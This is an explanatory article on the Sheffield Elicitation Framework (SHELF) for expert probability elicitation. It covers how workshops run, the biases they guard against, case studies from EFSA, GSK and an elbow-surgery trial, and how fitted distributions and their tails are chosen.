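# The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF): full expert workshops for the most important parameters, coarser judgements for the rest

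## What expert elicitation is and why it has to be rationed

Expert elicitation is the structured questioning of people who know a subject, so that they express what they know, and how unsure they are, as probabilities. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a method for doing this with a group of experts to produce probability distributions for numbers that nobody has measured well. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it at the University of Sheffield, and analysts in food safety, health economics and drug development use it to fill gaps in their models.

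A model here is a set of calculations that turns input numbers into a result somebody needs, such as how many people a contaminated food will make ill. Its uncertain inputs are called parameters (SHELF's documents call them quantities of interest), and there are usually many of them. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, gives the example of toxin-producing *E. coli* in its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014). The bacterium can travel from cattle to people along several routes through milk and meat. Each route has several stages at which contamination rises or falls, and every stage needs parameters. Most of these are only partly known, even though the organism is heavily studied. For a newly emerging disease, there may be no data at all.

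Asking experts properly is slow. O'Hagan, in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), describes a one-day SHELF workshop from July 2014, part of a project for the UK Department of Health. Five experts had to judge how many long-term illnesses there would be in 2035 among people aged 85 and over. They spent the morning on training, a practice run and a review of the evidence, and started work on that number at 14:15. The group discussion of a single quantity can take hours. Organisers also need time to prepare and write up the exercise. *Enhancing Expert Elicitation in Health Technology Assessment* describes an adapted SHELF exercise with two workshops, one of six experts and one of five, that took four months from preparation to written report.

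Even at an optimistic rate of two parameters a day, a model with 40 unknown parameters would occupy a whole trained panel for 20 days. Few experts would agree to that, and paying them would not entirely solve the problem, because people tire during long sequences of questions and their earlier answers start to influence later ones.

In practice, analysts use formal elicitation for only a few of a model's parameters. Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018), in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, reviewed 21 studies that used it to judge whether a medical technology was worth its price, and found this in all of them. Yet the demand for expert opinion is much larger. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, cite a review of 25 company submissions to the body that decides which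 treatments the English health service should fund. Of these, 23 used some kind of expert input, which informed 173 parameters. The input came through advisory boards, ad hoc consultation and surveys, and only four of the appraisals gave specific detail on the method. Models therefore include expert opinion whether or not it is formally elicited, and analysts have to choose which parameters to elicit carefully.

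### Distributions and simulation

A probability distribution spreads a total probability of 1 over the values that a parameter might have. An example from EFSA shows why a model needs distributions and not just best estimates. A proportion X of mosquitoes survives a first spray of insecticide, and a proportion Y of those survivors also survives a second, so the proportion surviving both is X times Y. Suppose that anything above 0.05% could cause trouble. If the best estimate for both X and Y is 2%, the model returns 0.04%, which looks reassuring.

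Now let the experts admit that the survival rate for one spraying could be anything from 0% to 4%, with every value in that range equally probable. This is a uniform distribution. Four numbers serve to summarise it, and they come up constantly in elicitation:

- The mean is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. Here it is 2%.
- The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance, here about 1.15%.
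- The median is the value that the truth is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, here 2% again.
- The quartiles, here 1% and 3%, cut the range on either side of the median into two equally probable parts, so that the median and the two quartiles together make four parts with a probability of 25% each.

In a normal distribution, or bell curve, the true value is about twice as likely to lie within one standard deviation of the mean as outside it. Analysts use this fact to give a rough margin of error a precise meaning when they set distributions quickly.

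EFSA assumes that the spray kills the same proportion each time, so X equals Y and the model's result is X squared. Monte Carlo simulation approximates the distribution of this result. A computer draws a value of X at random from its distribution, squares it, stores the answer and repeats the process, perhaps 10,000 times. This case is simple enough to work out exactly. The median result is 0.04%, the same as the naive estimate, but the mean is 0.053%, and the result has a probability of about 44% of exceeding the 0.05% threshold. Neither the mean nor this probability can be worked out from the single figure of 0.04%. The procedure is the same with 40 parameters, except that the computer draws a value for each of them in every round.

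Using words instead of numbers is even less reliable. If "small" means 1% to 15% and "very small" means below 1%, a rule that labels the product of two "small" survival rates "very small" can be wrong, because 15% times 15% is 2.25%.

### What the probabilities mean

Elicitation treats probability as a degree of belief. The more familiar definition, a long-run frequency such as the share of throws on which a die shows six, does not work for most of what experts have to judge. The share of goats with a certain disease in a certain district today, for example, is a single number that either exceeds 1% or does not, so there are no repetitions to count. EFSA explains degrees of belief using a bag that holds two red balls and three white ones. An expert who gives a probability of 0.4 to the claim that the disease rate exceeds 1% judges the claim exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from that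 bag without looking. Two experts can give different probabilities without either being mistaken, because they know different things.

Analysts also need to specify what the belief is about. Animals of one species differ in size, and weighing every one of them would not change that. Statisticians call this variability, or aleatory uncertainty. The mean size of the species is a single fixed number, and not knowing it is epistemic uncertainty. An expert asked loosely about "the range of sizes" may describe the spread of the animals when the analyst wanted the uncertainty about the mean, and the first range can be many times wider than the second. EFSA treats parameters as fixed values, and where cases vary, the parameter is usually the mean or some other summary of the variation.

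The two kinds of uncertainty are not always easy to separate. An expert who knows the national disease rate but not the rate in one district is unsure partly because districts vary and partly because they don't have the local figure. EFSA advises making the expert aware of both reasons without insisting on the vocabulary.

### Why unaided judgement is unreliable

Expert elicitation takes much longer than simply asking experts for their distributions, because experts do not have distributions ready to report. They construct an answer when asked, and the way they are asked affects that answer.

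Anchoring, the best-known effect, occurs when people start from whatever number is in their heads and adjust too little. O'Hagan tested it in ten training courses by asking participants about the number of Muslims counted in England and Wales in the 2011 census. Everyone gave the probability that the number was above 8 million and the probability that it was above 2 million, but a random half of each course answered the 8 million question first. There were about 90 people in each group, and those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities on average for both questions. O'Hagan concedes that the participants were not a proper random sample, but the pattern held for both questions in every course except one, where it failed for one question.

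Overconfidence matters more for a risk model, because it makes the final uncertainty look smaller than it is. In studies where people gave ranges they were 95% sure of, the ranges contained the true value less than 95% of the time, in some cases perhaps only 65%. Part of this shortfall may come from the experiments, because researchers who pick quiz questions about rivers and cities may favour surprising answers, and a low score on such questions doesn't prove overconfidence. But people also cannot feel the difference between 95% sure and nearly certain. O'Hagan asked one class to imagine a taxi journey to Heathrow that normally takes 33 minutes and to give an upper limit for the time. The average first answer was about 90 minutes, whether the question asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were almost sure of. This was one small class, but the result is evidence against taking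 a stated 95% literally.

Two further effects bear on how analysts prepare and word their questions. Experts give too much weight to evidence that comes easily to mind, usually recent work or their own, an effect psychologists call availability. People also tend to spread their probability too evenly over the categories a question offers. O'Hagan asked the class from the taxi exercise how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those given a single category for "less than 60" assigned it an average probability of 0.077, while those given the same range split into two categories assigned the two a total of 0.104 on average.

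Bringing several experts together adds knowledge but also creates risks. A forceful speaker can sway the group without knowing more than the others, junior people defer to senior ones, and quiet people drop out of the discussion. A group that has reached agreement may also be more confident in its view than the evidence its members exchanged justifies.

How badly all this affects real experts is less clear than the textbooks suggest. EFSA points out that much of the research used psychology students, who were not experts in what they were judging, and that most of it dealt with single probabilities rather than whole distributions. Still, nobody has shown that specialists are immune, so a protocol is a reasonable precaution. SHELF's precautions, which are also what make a workshop expensive, include training, a written summary of the evidence, private judgements before any discussion, and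 a facilitator who is expert in the process and keeps the group in order.

### Where SHELF came from

SHELF grew out of two projects. From 2003 to 2006 O'Hagan led a study of elicitation, funded by the National Health Service, in which statisticians worked with psychologists. Its main product was *Uncertain Judgements* (2006), a book reviewing the field. In his *Academic pages*, O'Hagan traces the framework to that study and to the discovery that almost no training material existed for people who wanted to run an elicitation. On his *SHELF* page, he says the main spur was a project on microbial risk assessment led by Helen Clough at Liverpool and Marc Kennedy at a government science laboratory. Andy Hart, a colleague of Kennedy's, encouraged the idea. O'Hagan and Oakley produced a free package of forms, advice and software, meant to let even an untrained facilitator run a competent session.

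The first version of SHELF appeared in 2008. Version 2, in September 2010, brought new procedures and rewritten software, and version 3, in October 2016, added methods for judging several related quantities together. Version 4 followed in June 2019 and is still the current version of the package. According to the University of Sheffield's *Download SHELF* page, its additions include a document on how to handle many quantities of interest, which is the problem of rationing. The accompanying software is updated separately, and its version 1.13.0 came out in April 2026 (Oakley, 2026, *SHELF*).

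In 2014, EFSA recommended a form of SHELF as one of three protocols, in guidance that O'Hagan and Oakley helped prepare. SHELF has since become common in medicine. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a survey of elicitation for clinical trials, found some variation of SHELF in over half of the publications it covered.

### From a long list of parameters to a few workshops

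EFSA allocates scarce expert time to parameters in order of importance. Analysts first search the literature and set aside every parameter for which it supplies a precise value, an estimate with a known error, or a figure for something so similar that a slightly wider margin covers the difference. For each remaining parameter, they make a minimal assessment, which is a rough distribution of their own based on a best estimate and a margin of error. They then rank these parameters using a sensitivity analysis, which in its simplest form means moving one parameter at a time across its margin and recording how much the model's result changes. The highest-ranked parameters go to full workshops, as many as time and money allow. Lower-ranked parameters either keep their rough distributions, because they are judged to contribute little to the uncertainty in the result, or get an intermediate treatment,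 such as the semi-formal elicitation that EFSA's later *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* lists among the options. EFSA does not allow analysts to base the final analysis on minimal assessments alone, and if none of the important parameters has had a full elicitation, the report must warn that its conclusions may be unreliable. Once every parameter has a distribution, the analysts run the model by simulation to obtain a distribution for the result.

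## How a full SHELF workshop runs

A group of experts judges the top-ranked parameters one at a time. Forms in the SHELF package set the order of the steps. The facilitator completes one form for the preliminaries of the meeting and another for each parameter. EFSA has filled in a set of these forms for an invented example about bacteria multiplying in food during transport across Europe.

### Before the meeting

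The analysts begin by turning the parameter into a question whose answer could in principle be measured. In EFSA's example, the model requires an estimate of how much the bacteria grow in transit. If the analysts simply asked for "the growth rate", each expert could imagine a different journey. Instead, the analysts ask how many bacteria a gram of food will contain at the end of one randomly selected journey, if it contained 100 on entering the EU. Because the question is about one random journey, the experts' answer has to cover the differences between journeys as well as ignorance about the typical journey.

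The best wording for a question depends on the evidence the experts know. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes more than 30 SHELF elicitations at the drug company GSK. For one heart-disease trial, the experts judged the hazard ratio directly because earlier trials of similar drugs had all reported it. This ratio is roughly the rate of bad events on the drug divided by the rate without it. For a rare disease with no such trials, GSK asked what proportion of patients would get worse within 18 months on placebo and how that proportion would differ on the drug. Its statisticians calculated the hazard ratio from the answers. Similarly, the experts at the Department of Health workshop on long-term illness judged only the percentage change in the illness rate, because existing data covered the 2012 rate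 and the future population.

In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts, since a larger group usually lengthens the discussion without adding much knowledge. They should be willing to listen. He suggests that organisers ask an eminent expert with immovable opinions to send them in writing, and leave out anyone who would defer to another member. The Department of Health panel combined a statistician, a director of public health, a health service officer, a policy analyst and an epidemiologist. Finding impartial people can be difficult. At GSK, those who knew a drug best often worked on it or treated patients who badly needed it, and without careful guidance some experts described the effect they hoped for. The company tries to include some experts from outside the project. Everyone declares their interests at the start of a workshop, but declaring an interest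 does not exclude anyone.

The evidence dossier is meant to counter the availability effect. The organisers send a first draft to the experts, who add any studies they know of, and everyone receives the final version. The group goes through it at the start of the meeting and returns to the relevant parts before considering each parameter. Experts may criticise the evidence at that point, but they should not mention likely values, which would act as anchors for everyone else.

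The workshop also needs a recorder to write down the judgements and the reasons for them, and an analyst to run the software that turns the judgements into curves. GSK gives both jobs to a second facilitator. EFSA also allows specialist advisers, who explain one part of the evidence but make no judgements, so the group can hear from more people without growing.

### Training and private judgements

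EFSA allows one to two hours for training, because people with decades of experience may never have expressed their uncertainty as a probability distribution. The facilitator asks the experts to be honest rather than cautious. Experts in food safety may overstate a danger out of caution, and if the agency then adds its own safety margin, the final assessment becomes too pessimistic. The group also practises on a quantity that the facilitator knows and the experts do not, such as the area of the Mediterranean Sea, and learns the true figure afterwards.

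Imaginary bets help explain what a median is. Suppose an expert proposes a median of 2. The facilitator offers a choice between two bets with the same reward, one that pays if the true value is below 2 and one that pays if it is above 2. An expert who prefers the first bet has set the median too high.

The experts then turn to the real parameter and work privately. Each writes down a lower and an upper plausible limit, chosen so that a true value outside them would be very surprising. The limits come first so that experts consider extreme values before a central one. This counters anchoring and overconfidence, since an expert who starts with a best estimate tends to give too narrow a range. When the experts then judge the median, the two limits pull it in opposite directions, and O'Hagan expects their effects largely to cancel.

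The experts' lower and upper limits carry no exact probability. To test them, the facilitator asks the experts to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside their range. Each expert should think the report is probably wrong, and any who would believe it need a wider range. The facilitator then announces the lowest and highest limits in the group and invites everyone to reconsider their own. In EFSA's example, the lower limits run from 0 to 25 bacteria per gram. The facilitator asks whether all the contamination could plausibly disappear during a journey, and the group settles on 5 as the lower limit and 5,000 as the upper.

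Next, each expert writes down a median and two quartiles. Beginners tend to put the median halfway between the limits and each quartile halfway between the median and a limit. Placing the quartiles this way is almost always a mistake, because values near the median are usually much more probable than values near the limits.

Experts find quartiles hard to judge even after training. Some of GSK's experts gave answers that implied U-shaped curves, with the extremes more probable than the middle, which they did not believe. GSK now prefers the roulette method, in which experts place counters in a row of bins to show how probable each range of values is. O'Hagan thinks this method encourages people to spread their counters too evenly or aim for a pleasing shape. SHELF's guidance recommends quartiles or tertiles (which divide the range into three equally probable parts).

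### Discussing the reasons

Once everyone has finished, the analyst fits a curve to each expert's numbers and shows the curves together, labelled with letters or numbers instead of names. The experts explain why they differ, referring to the dossier where they can. In EFSA's example, the four experts' medians are 100, 200, 350 and 500. The expert who said 200 realises that most journeys do not take place under controlled conditions and decides that 200 was too low. Two others lower their upper quartiles after hearing from an adviser.

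Discussion can also reveal that the experts have been answering different questions. In one GSK workshop on how many patients would respond to the standard treatment, the private curves fell into three clusters. The two most optimistic experts had been thinking of patients new to treatment, while the two most pessimistic had been thinking of patients for whom the standard treatment had already failed. Averaging the curves would have mixed answers about two populations. The facilitator clarified that the trial was meant for patients with severe disease, and the group then agreed on a distribution.

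The facilitator encourages quiet experts to speak, stops repetition and aggression, and tries to judge how strong each argument is without giving it double weight because two people make it. The facilitator sums up the main points, often on a flip chart, so that the experts can correct the summary before it goes into the record.

### The rational impartial observer

After the discussion, the experts have to produce one distribution even though they still disagree. The facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing their private judgements and hearing the whole discussion. Such an observer would give more weight to the arguments they found more persuasive, without siding completely with any one expert.

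SHELF does not require experts to agree fully in their personal beliefs, because discussion rarely achieves this. A facilitator who pressed them to agree would get a distribution that nobody held. Similarly, if one expert says 10 and another says 20, they might settle on 15 to be polite, though neither thinks 15 reflects the evidence. Discussing what the observer would believe gives them something to argue about other than their own positions.

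The agreed distribution represents, at least notionally, the observer's belief. O'Hagan points out that an average calculated from several experts' distributions does not represent what any person believes, and that a group may not have a belief of its own. The observer's belief is also what the users of a model need, since they want to know what it is reasonable to believe given everything the experts know. The experts make the judgement themselves because they understand one another's arguments best. The weakness is that nobody can check the result against a real observer, and the experts have to judge how persuasive their own arguments were.

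The facilitator usually changes the form of the question at this stage, because experts asked for the observer's median would probably haggle over their own medians. Instead, the facilitator picks three values and asks what probability the observer would give to the truth lying below or above each. The probability beyond each of the outer two values should be roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The middle value should avoid a probability of exactly 0.5, which experts can easily give without thinking. This method is unsuitable for the private round because the facilitator's numbers would act as anchors, but by now the experts have heard so many numbers that three more should do little harm.

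The analyst fits a curve to the experts' answers and tells the group what it implies, such as a 10% chance that the value is above some figure. The experts can then revise their judgements. In EFSA's example, they find that the first curve understates the risk of heavy contamination and raise the median from 275 to 330.

In O'Hagan's experience, groups have never failed to agree on the observer's distribution, but GSK's groups have sometimes failed to do so. In one workshop on a rare disease, experts judged how many patients on placebo would have a flare-up during a trial. One physician expected doctors to cut patients' usual medicine temporarily, so that they had enough flare-ups to qualify, and then restore it, which would fill the trial with stable patients. Another expected doctors to recruit the patients the trial was designed for. The group agreed on one distribution that left out the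 second physician's view and kept a separate distribution for that view. GSK then calculated the trial's chance of success under both and reworded the entry rules to reduce the risk the first physician described. EFSA also allows a separate distribution for each faction.

### Confident and senior voices

Confident or senior people can still prevail in the discussion. In their 2024 recommendations, Soares and colleagues list bias from group interaction among SHELF's drawbacks and add that seeking consensus may make the final distribution too narrow. They see the rational impartial observer as a partial remedy that depends on an experienced facilitator.

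SHELF's first safeguard is the private round. Junior experts write down their judgements before a senior colleague has spoken, and the facilitator can later check whose view is missing from the agreed distribution. The facilitator can also calculate a simple average of the private distributions, without showing it to the group. If the agreed distribution is much narrower than this average and nothing in the discussion explains why, groupthink may be the cause, and the facilitator should challenge the result. When the private curves overlap heavily, GSK sometimes shows the experts the average and asks whether it is a fair summary. This saves time, but EFSA advises against showing the average because it could push the experts towards that answer.

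The written record lets outsiders check the process. In O'Hagan's own workshop, for example, the Department of Health panel gave a probability of 0.2 to an increase of more than 4% in the illness rate, although only one expert had privately given it less than 0.25. O'Hagan says the group was questioned about this and had its reasons, but the record leaves out the exchange, and he concedes that a reader would rightly wonder about it. The record gives experts some protection by hiding from later readers who said what, but everyone in the room knows who is speaking. Junior experts still have to defend their views in front of senior ones, so much depends on the facilitator. This is hard to reconcile with the SHELF website's claim that untrained facilitators can manage with the documents alone. EFSA considers experience in managing expert groups essential.

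### A workshop on pain after elbow replacement

*Pain score distribution* (Watts, Hamoodi and colleagues, 2026) reports the private and agreed judgements from a SHELF elicitation about broken elbows that surgeons cannot repair. Surgeons can instead replace the whole joint or only the end of the upper-arm bone. The team wanted to plan a trial comparing pain after the two operations, on a scale from 0 (no pain) to 50, but no study had used that scale for these patients.

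Seven surgeons took part, from Belgium, France, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The organisers sought a balance between surgeons who mostly performed one operation and those who mostly performed the other. The dossier summarised a systematic review of studies that used other pain scales. It also summarised a study of other elbow patients, to help the surgeons convert between scales. Each surgeon had a one-to-one online session, including a practice question, before the group met on Zoom. The first parameter was the median pain score a year after total replacement.

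| Expert | Lower limit | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| D | 10 | 12 | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| E | 7 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 26 |
| F | 10 | 13 | 16 | 18 | 22 |
| G | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| Agreed distribution | – | 10.6 | 13.6 | 16.8 | – |

The group decided that the observer would give a probability of 0.2 to a score below 10, 0.7 to one below 16 and 0.9 to one below 20. The agreed median is lower than six of the seven private medians, and the gap between the agreed quartiles is wider than six of the seven private gaps. Five surgeons had privately set their lower limit at 10 or higher, and a simple average of the seven private judgements would have given scores below 10 a probability of at most 0.11, compared with the agreed 0.2. Discussion did not make the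 group overconfident in this case. The group may even have overcorrected, and only a trial could show whether the wider distribution was better.

The surgeons disagreed more about the second parameter, the difference in median pain between the two operations. Their private medians ranged from 0 to 10 points of extra pain after partial replacement. Expert D considered any difference below 5 implausible, while Experts E and G gave no difference as their best estimate. The agreed distribution has a median of 3.4 and quartiles of −0.3 and 7.1, so there is a real chance that partial replacement is less painful. Watts and colleagues concluded that a trial was unlikely to show that either operation was clearly less painful, and suggested testing whether partial replacement is no worse.

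The exercise had several weaknesses. The facilitator was an elbow surgeon who had also written the dossier, whereas a SHELF facilitator should be an expert in the process. Only one of the seven experts opened the online training course. The surgeons also had to imagine the medians from 100 trials. Medians from small trials vary more by chance, so the answers may mix chance variation with uncertainty about the true value. GSK tries to prevent this by telling its experts to imagine one infinitely large trial. The published judgements about how much scores vary between patients after total replacement are also inconsistent. They include a median of 12 and an upper quartile equal to the upper limit of 20, but the fitted curve has a mean of 9.

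### What a workshop costs

EFSA advises allowing at least a full day for a single parameter. Later parameters go faster, and a good group may manage four to six in two days. Two days is a sensible length for a workshop because experts lose concentration after two or at most three. At that rate, a panel of six experts spends two or three expert-days on each parameter. Assuming seven-hour days, each parameter takes about two and a half to three and a half hours of meeting time, including training. The Department of Health panel produced three distributions in its single day.

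The organisers' work takes longer than the meeting, because they have to recruit experts, write the dossier, test the questions and complete the record. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns that formal elicitation of any kind can easily take months or years. The elbow team held seven individual sessions and a group meeting to obtain four distributions. O'Hagan defends the expense on the grounds that collecting data of equal value would almost always cost more. That argument is strongest for a parameter that could change a decision.

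### Remote meetings and single experts

Video meetings save travel but make it harder to involve every expert fully in the discussion. When its experts are spread over several sites, GSK puts an experienced facilitator at each one to help the lead facilitator gauge the experts' reactions. The elbow team held the private round in individual calls, which gave each surgeon the facilitator's full attention but required more meetings.

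Lan, Plint and colleagues (2022), in *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution*, changed the method much more. They wanted to estimate how often infants with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, would need hospital admission under two treatments. Fifteen clinicians in North America, Australia and New Zealand received the dossier a week before joining one of three Zoom workshops. The clinicians read a description of one infant and judged how many of 100 similar infants would be admitted within seven days. They gave plausible limits and a best estimate, discussed their answers, and then revised them individually. The team averaged the 15 final distributions with equal weights rather than using a rational impartial observer, partly because the clinicians were not available for long sessions. It also treated the plausible limits as an exact 95% range, which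 SHELF deliberately avoids.

SHELF's developers say it needs only trivial modification for use with a single expert. The dossier, training and private judgements stay the same, and the expert's own distribution becomes the result. Scientists can also act as their own facilitators. But the result then depends heavily on which expert is asked. The elbow team would have got quartiles of 14 and 16 from Expert G alone, and 8 and 12 from Expert C alone.

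## How a few judgements become a probability distribution

A workshop gives the analyst about three numbers for each parameter, but a simulation needs a complete distribution to draw values from. Experts give a few points on the cumulative distribution, which is the probability that the parameter lies at or below each possible value. The analyst then fits a curve that passes through or close to those points. Experts give points rather than a mean and a standard deviation, which EFSA warns are hard for people to judge even with a plot of the curve in front of them.

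### Three ways of asking

In the quartile method, the expert sets limits and a median, then splits the range on each side of the median into two equally likely parts. The facilitator can make this easier by asking the expert to suppose that the true value is below the median. The lower quartile is then the new median. The bets that test a median can also test quartiles. Suppose an expert gives limits of 0 and 100, a median of 20 and quartiles of 10 and 40. The expert should be equally happy to bet on 0 to 10, 10 to 20, 20 to 40 or 40 to 100, although the last range is six times as wide as the first.

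Thinking in ratios can help when the upper limit is many times the lower one, though EFSA offers this as a prompt rather than a rule. If the limits are 1 and 9, the halfway point is 5, but a median of 3 may be more sensible because it is three times the lower limit and a third of the upper one.

The tertile method keeps the limits and the median but replaces the quartiles with tertiles, so the expert compares three ranges instead of four and does not have to divide the range on either side of the median.

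The quartile and tertile methods both avoid extreme probabilities. EFSA cites a review of experiments which concluded that asking for quartiles or tertiles produces less overconfidence than asking for the 5th and 95th percentiles (the values that the truth has a 5% and a 95% probability of falling below). But Alhussain and Oakley (2017), in *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances*, report that experts may find moderate percentiles harder to judge. They asked their own expert for the 5th and 95th percentiles, accepting some loss of accuracy so that the expert could answer comfortably.

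For the roulette method, EFSA suggests dividing the plausible range into ten bins and giving the expert 20 chips to place in them. Each chip is worth a probability of 0.05, so four chips in a bin give it 0.2. The end bins should stay empty unless the limits are physical, because a chip there suggests the range is too narrow. The expert only has to judge how much more probable one bin is than another, and can watch the distribution take shape. However, 20 chips can't express a probability between 0 and 0.05, such as 1 in 100.

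EFSA knows of no evidence that clearly favours any one method, and suggests letting experts try several during training if there is time.

### Fitting a curve

The analyst first chooses a family of distributions, meaning a set of curves that share one formula and differ only in a few adjustable constants, usually two. The nature of the parameter narrows the choice:

- A beta distribution suits a proportion, because it cannot go below 0 or above 1.
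- A gamma or lognormal distribution suits a quantity with a lower limit and no definite upper one. In a lognormal, the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution.
- A normal or Student-t distribution suits beliefs that are symmetrical about the median. The Student-t looks like a normal curve but gives more probability to extreme values. A setting called the degrees of freedom controls how much more, with low numbers giving the heaviest tails.

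Next, the analyst looks for the constants that bring the curve closest to the experts' answers. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the values the experts judged, p₁, p₂ and p₃ the cumulative probabilities they attached to them, and F(x) the fitted curve's probability of a value at or below x. The software adjusts the constants until this sum is as small as possible:

[F(x₁) − p₁]² + [F(x₂) − p₂]² + [F(x₃) − p₃]²

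EFSA admits that there is no theoretical reason to prefer squared gaps to other measures of closeness, but the method usually finds a good fit if one exists. The fit is rarely perfect, because two constants generally cannot match three judgements exactly.

The SHELF software fits several families of distributions at once and reports the remaining sum for each. Its guide, *Getting Started with SHELF*, uses an example in which two experts judge a candidate's share of the vote. They agree on a median of 30% and quartiles of 25% and 40%. The best fit is a log-Student-t distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a Student-t distribution. The guide suggests that the analyst might still prefer a beta distribution scaled to run from 0% to 100%, since a vote share must lie in that range. The beta distribution fits less closely, giving a probability of 0.283 below 25% where the experts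 had said 0.25.

The experts at the Department of Health workshop on long-term illness made a similar compromise. O'Hagan writes in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that they rejected a Student-t curve because it was symmetrical and their beliefs were not. They accepted a lognormal curve that started at −2%, which ruled out a fall of more than 2% in the illness rate. They knew this was too strict but thought such a fall improbable enough to ignore. A loose fit matters less in the private round, where the curves are only used to start the discussion.

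Sometimes no standard family of distributions fits the experts' judgements. They may believe that a value will be small if an event happens and large if it does not, which implies a curve with two peaks. EFSA recommends splitting such a question into three: the probability of the event, the distribution if it happens and the distribution if it does not.

### The same judgements with different tails

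Suppose a group has agreed on a median of 40 and quartiles of 30 and 53.3 for a parameter that cannot be negative. The median is 4/3 of the lower quartile, and the upper quartile is 4/3 of the median, so a lognormal distribution fits the judgements exactly. The logarithm of the parameter then has a normal distribution, whose upper quartile lies 0.674 standard deviations above its median. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore ln(53.3/40) / 0.674, or about 0.427. The 99th percentile lies 2.326 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, so for the parameter it is 40 × exp(2.326 × 0.427), or about 108.

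A log-Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, the SHELF software's default, fits the same judgements just as exactly. Its upper quartile lies 0.765 scale units above the median on the logarithmic scale, so one unit is 0.288 / 0.765, or about 0.376. But its 99th percentile is 4.541 units up, at 40 × exp(4.541 × 0.376), or about 221. Two other families fit less exactly:

| Family | Fitted probability below 30, 40 and 53.3 | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
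|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.26, 0.48, 0.76 | 63 | 81 |
| Gamma | 0.25, 0.49, 0.75 | 67 | 95 |
| Lognormal | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 69 | 108 |
| Log-Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 74 | 221 |

The normal curve is a poor choice here because it gives a probability of about 1% to negative values. The other three are defensible. The sum of squares is zero for both the lognormal and the log-Student-t, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Because the three judgements determine only the middle of the distribution, the tail depends on which family the analyst chooses.

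That choice can also make the simulation's average unstable. The lognormal has a mean of about 44, but the log-Student-t has no finite mean. In a run of 10,000 draws from it, about one draw will be above 169,000, which alone adds at least 17 to the average. An analyst who wants a heavy tail therefore needs to cap it at a value the experts consider possible.

### Feedback and overfitting

Any fitted curve includes judgements that the experts never made. Analysts can check these through feedback, by telling the experts what the curve implies, or through overfitting, by asking for at least one judgement more than they need to fix the constants and seeing whether the curve agrees with it. (Statisticians elsewhere use the same word for a model that follows its data too closely.)

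EFSA recommends showing the experts the 1st and 99th percentiles of the fitted distribution. The facilitator can ask whether a value as large as the 99th percentile would surprise them, or whether they can think of a reason for it. In the example above, the log-Student-t gives a 3% probability to values above 120, compared with 0.5% for the lognormal. Experts who had set their upper limit at 120 would have good grounds to reject the log-Student-t.

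These questions would have been useful in EFSA's bacteria example. The facilitator shows the experts the 10th and 90th percentiles of the final lognormal, 42 and 2,330 bacteria per gram, and they accept the curve. But its 99th percentile is about 12,000, and it puts nearly 4% probability on values above the agreed upper limit of 5,000. This conflict can arise because SHELF's fitting, as O'Hagan describes it, does not use the plausible limits unless the analyst chooses a bounded family of distributions.

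Experts who are shown feedback may accept it without much thought. Overfitting makes them think but also tires them, so EFSA considers feedback, which is quicker, the better option when one sitting has to produce several distributions. With either check, the analyst has to ask about a part of the curve where the candidate distributions differ. In the worked example, asking about the upper tertile would not help, because the lognormal puts it at 48.1 and the log-Student-t at 47.8. At the 90th percentile the two curves give 69 and 74, and an expert would still have to be unusually sure of the answer to tell them apart.

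### How precise the judgements are

Experts cannot usually give exact percentiles. Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, imagined an expert whose beliefs followed a normal curve exactly. The median and quartiles fitted a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution equally well, although its 99th percentile lies about nine times as far from the median as the normal curve's. Gosling then added the 10th and 90th percentiles, making five judgements, but allowed for small errors in each, so a stated 90th percentile might really be the expert's 87.5th or 92.5th. Almost any symmetrical curve with a single peak could still fit. Gosling thought the problem might be worse in practice, because errors probably grow towards the tails.

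In *Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly*, O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty, so the imperfection lies in the elicitation. An expert may say 0.23 but cannot judge a probability as precisely as 0.23076. EFSA adds that the same expert would probably give different answers on a different day, even under the same protocol.

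An imprecise answer distorts the fitted distribution more for some questions than for others. In the worked example, overstating the upper quartile by 2 would raise the lognormal's standard deviation by about 13% if the analyst fitted the distribution using only that judgement and the median. The same error in the upper tertile would raise it by about 22%, because the tertile is closer to the median.

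Alhussain and Oakley deal with this problem for a parameter that describes how much individuals vary. Experts can hardly judge a variance directly, so the facilitator asks about a proportion instead. If exam marks follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60, and an expert is sure that between 25% and 45% of students score from 60 to 70, the standard deviation must be between about 6 and 15 marks. But an answer of 10% would imply a standard deviation of 39, and an answer of 5% would imply 80, though an expert might not feel much difference between the two answers. Alhussain and Oakley suggest asking about a wider range of marks in such cases, so that a small change in the answer has less effect on the implied standard deviation.

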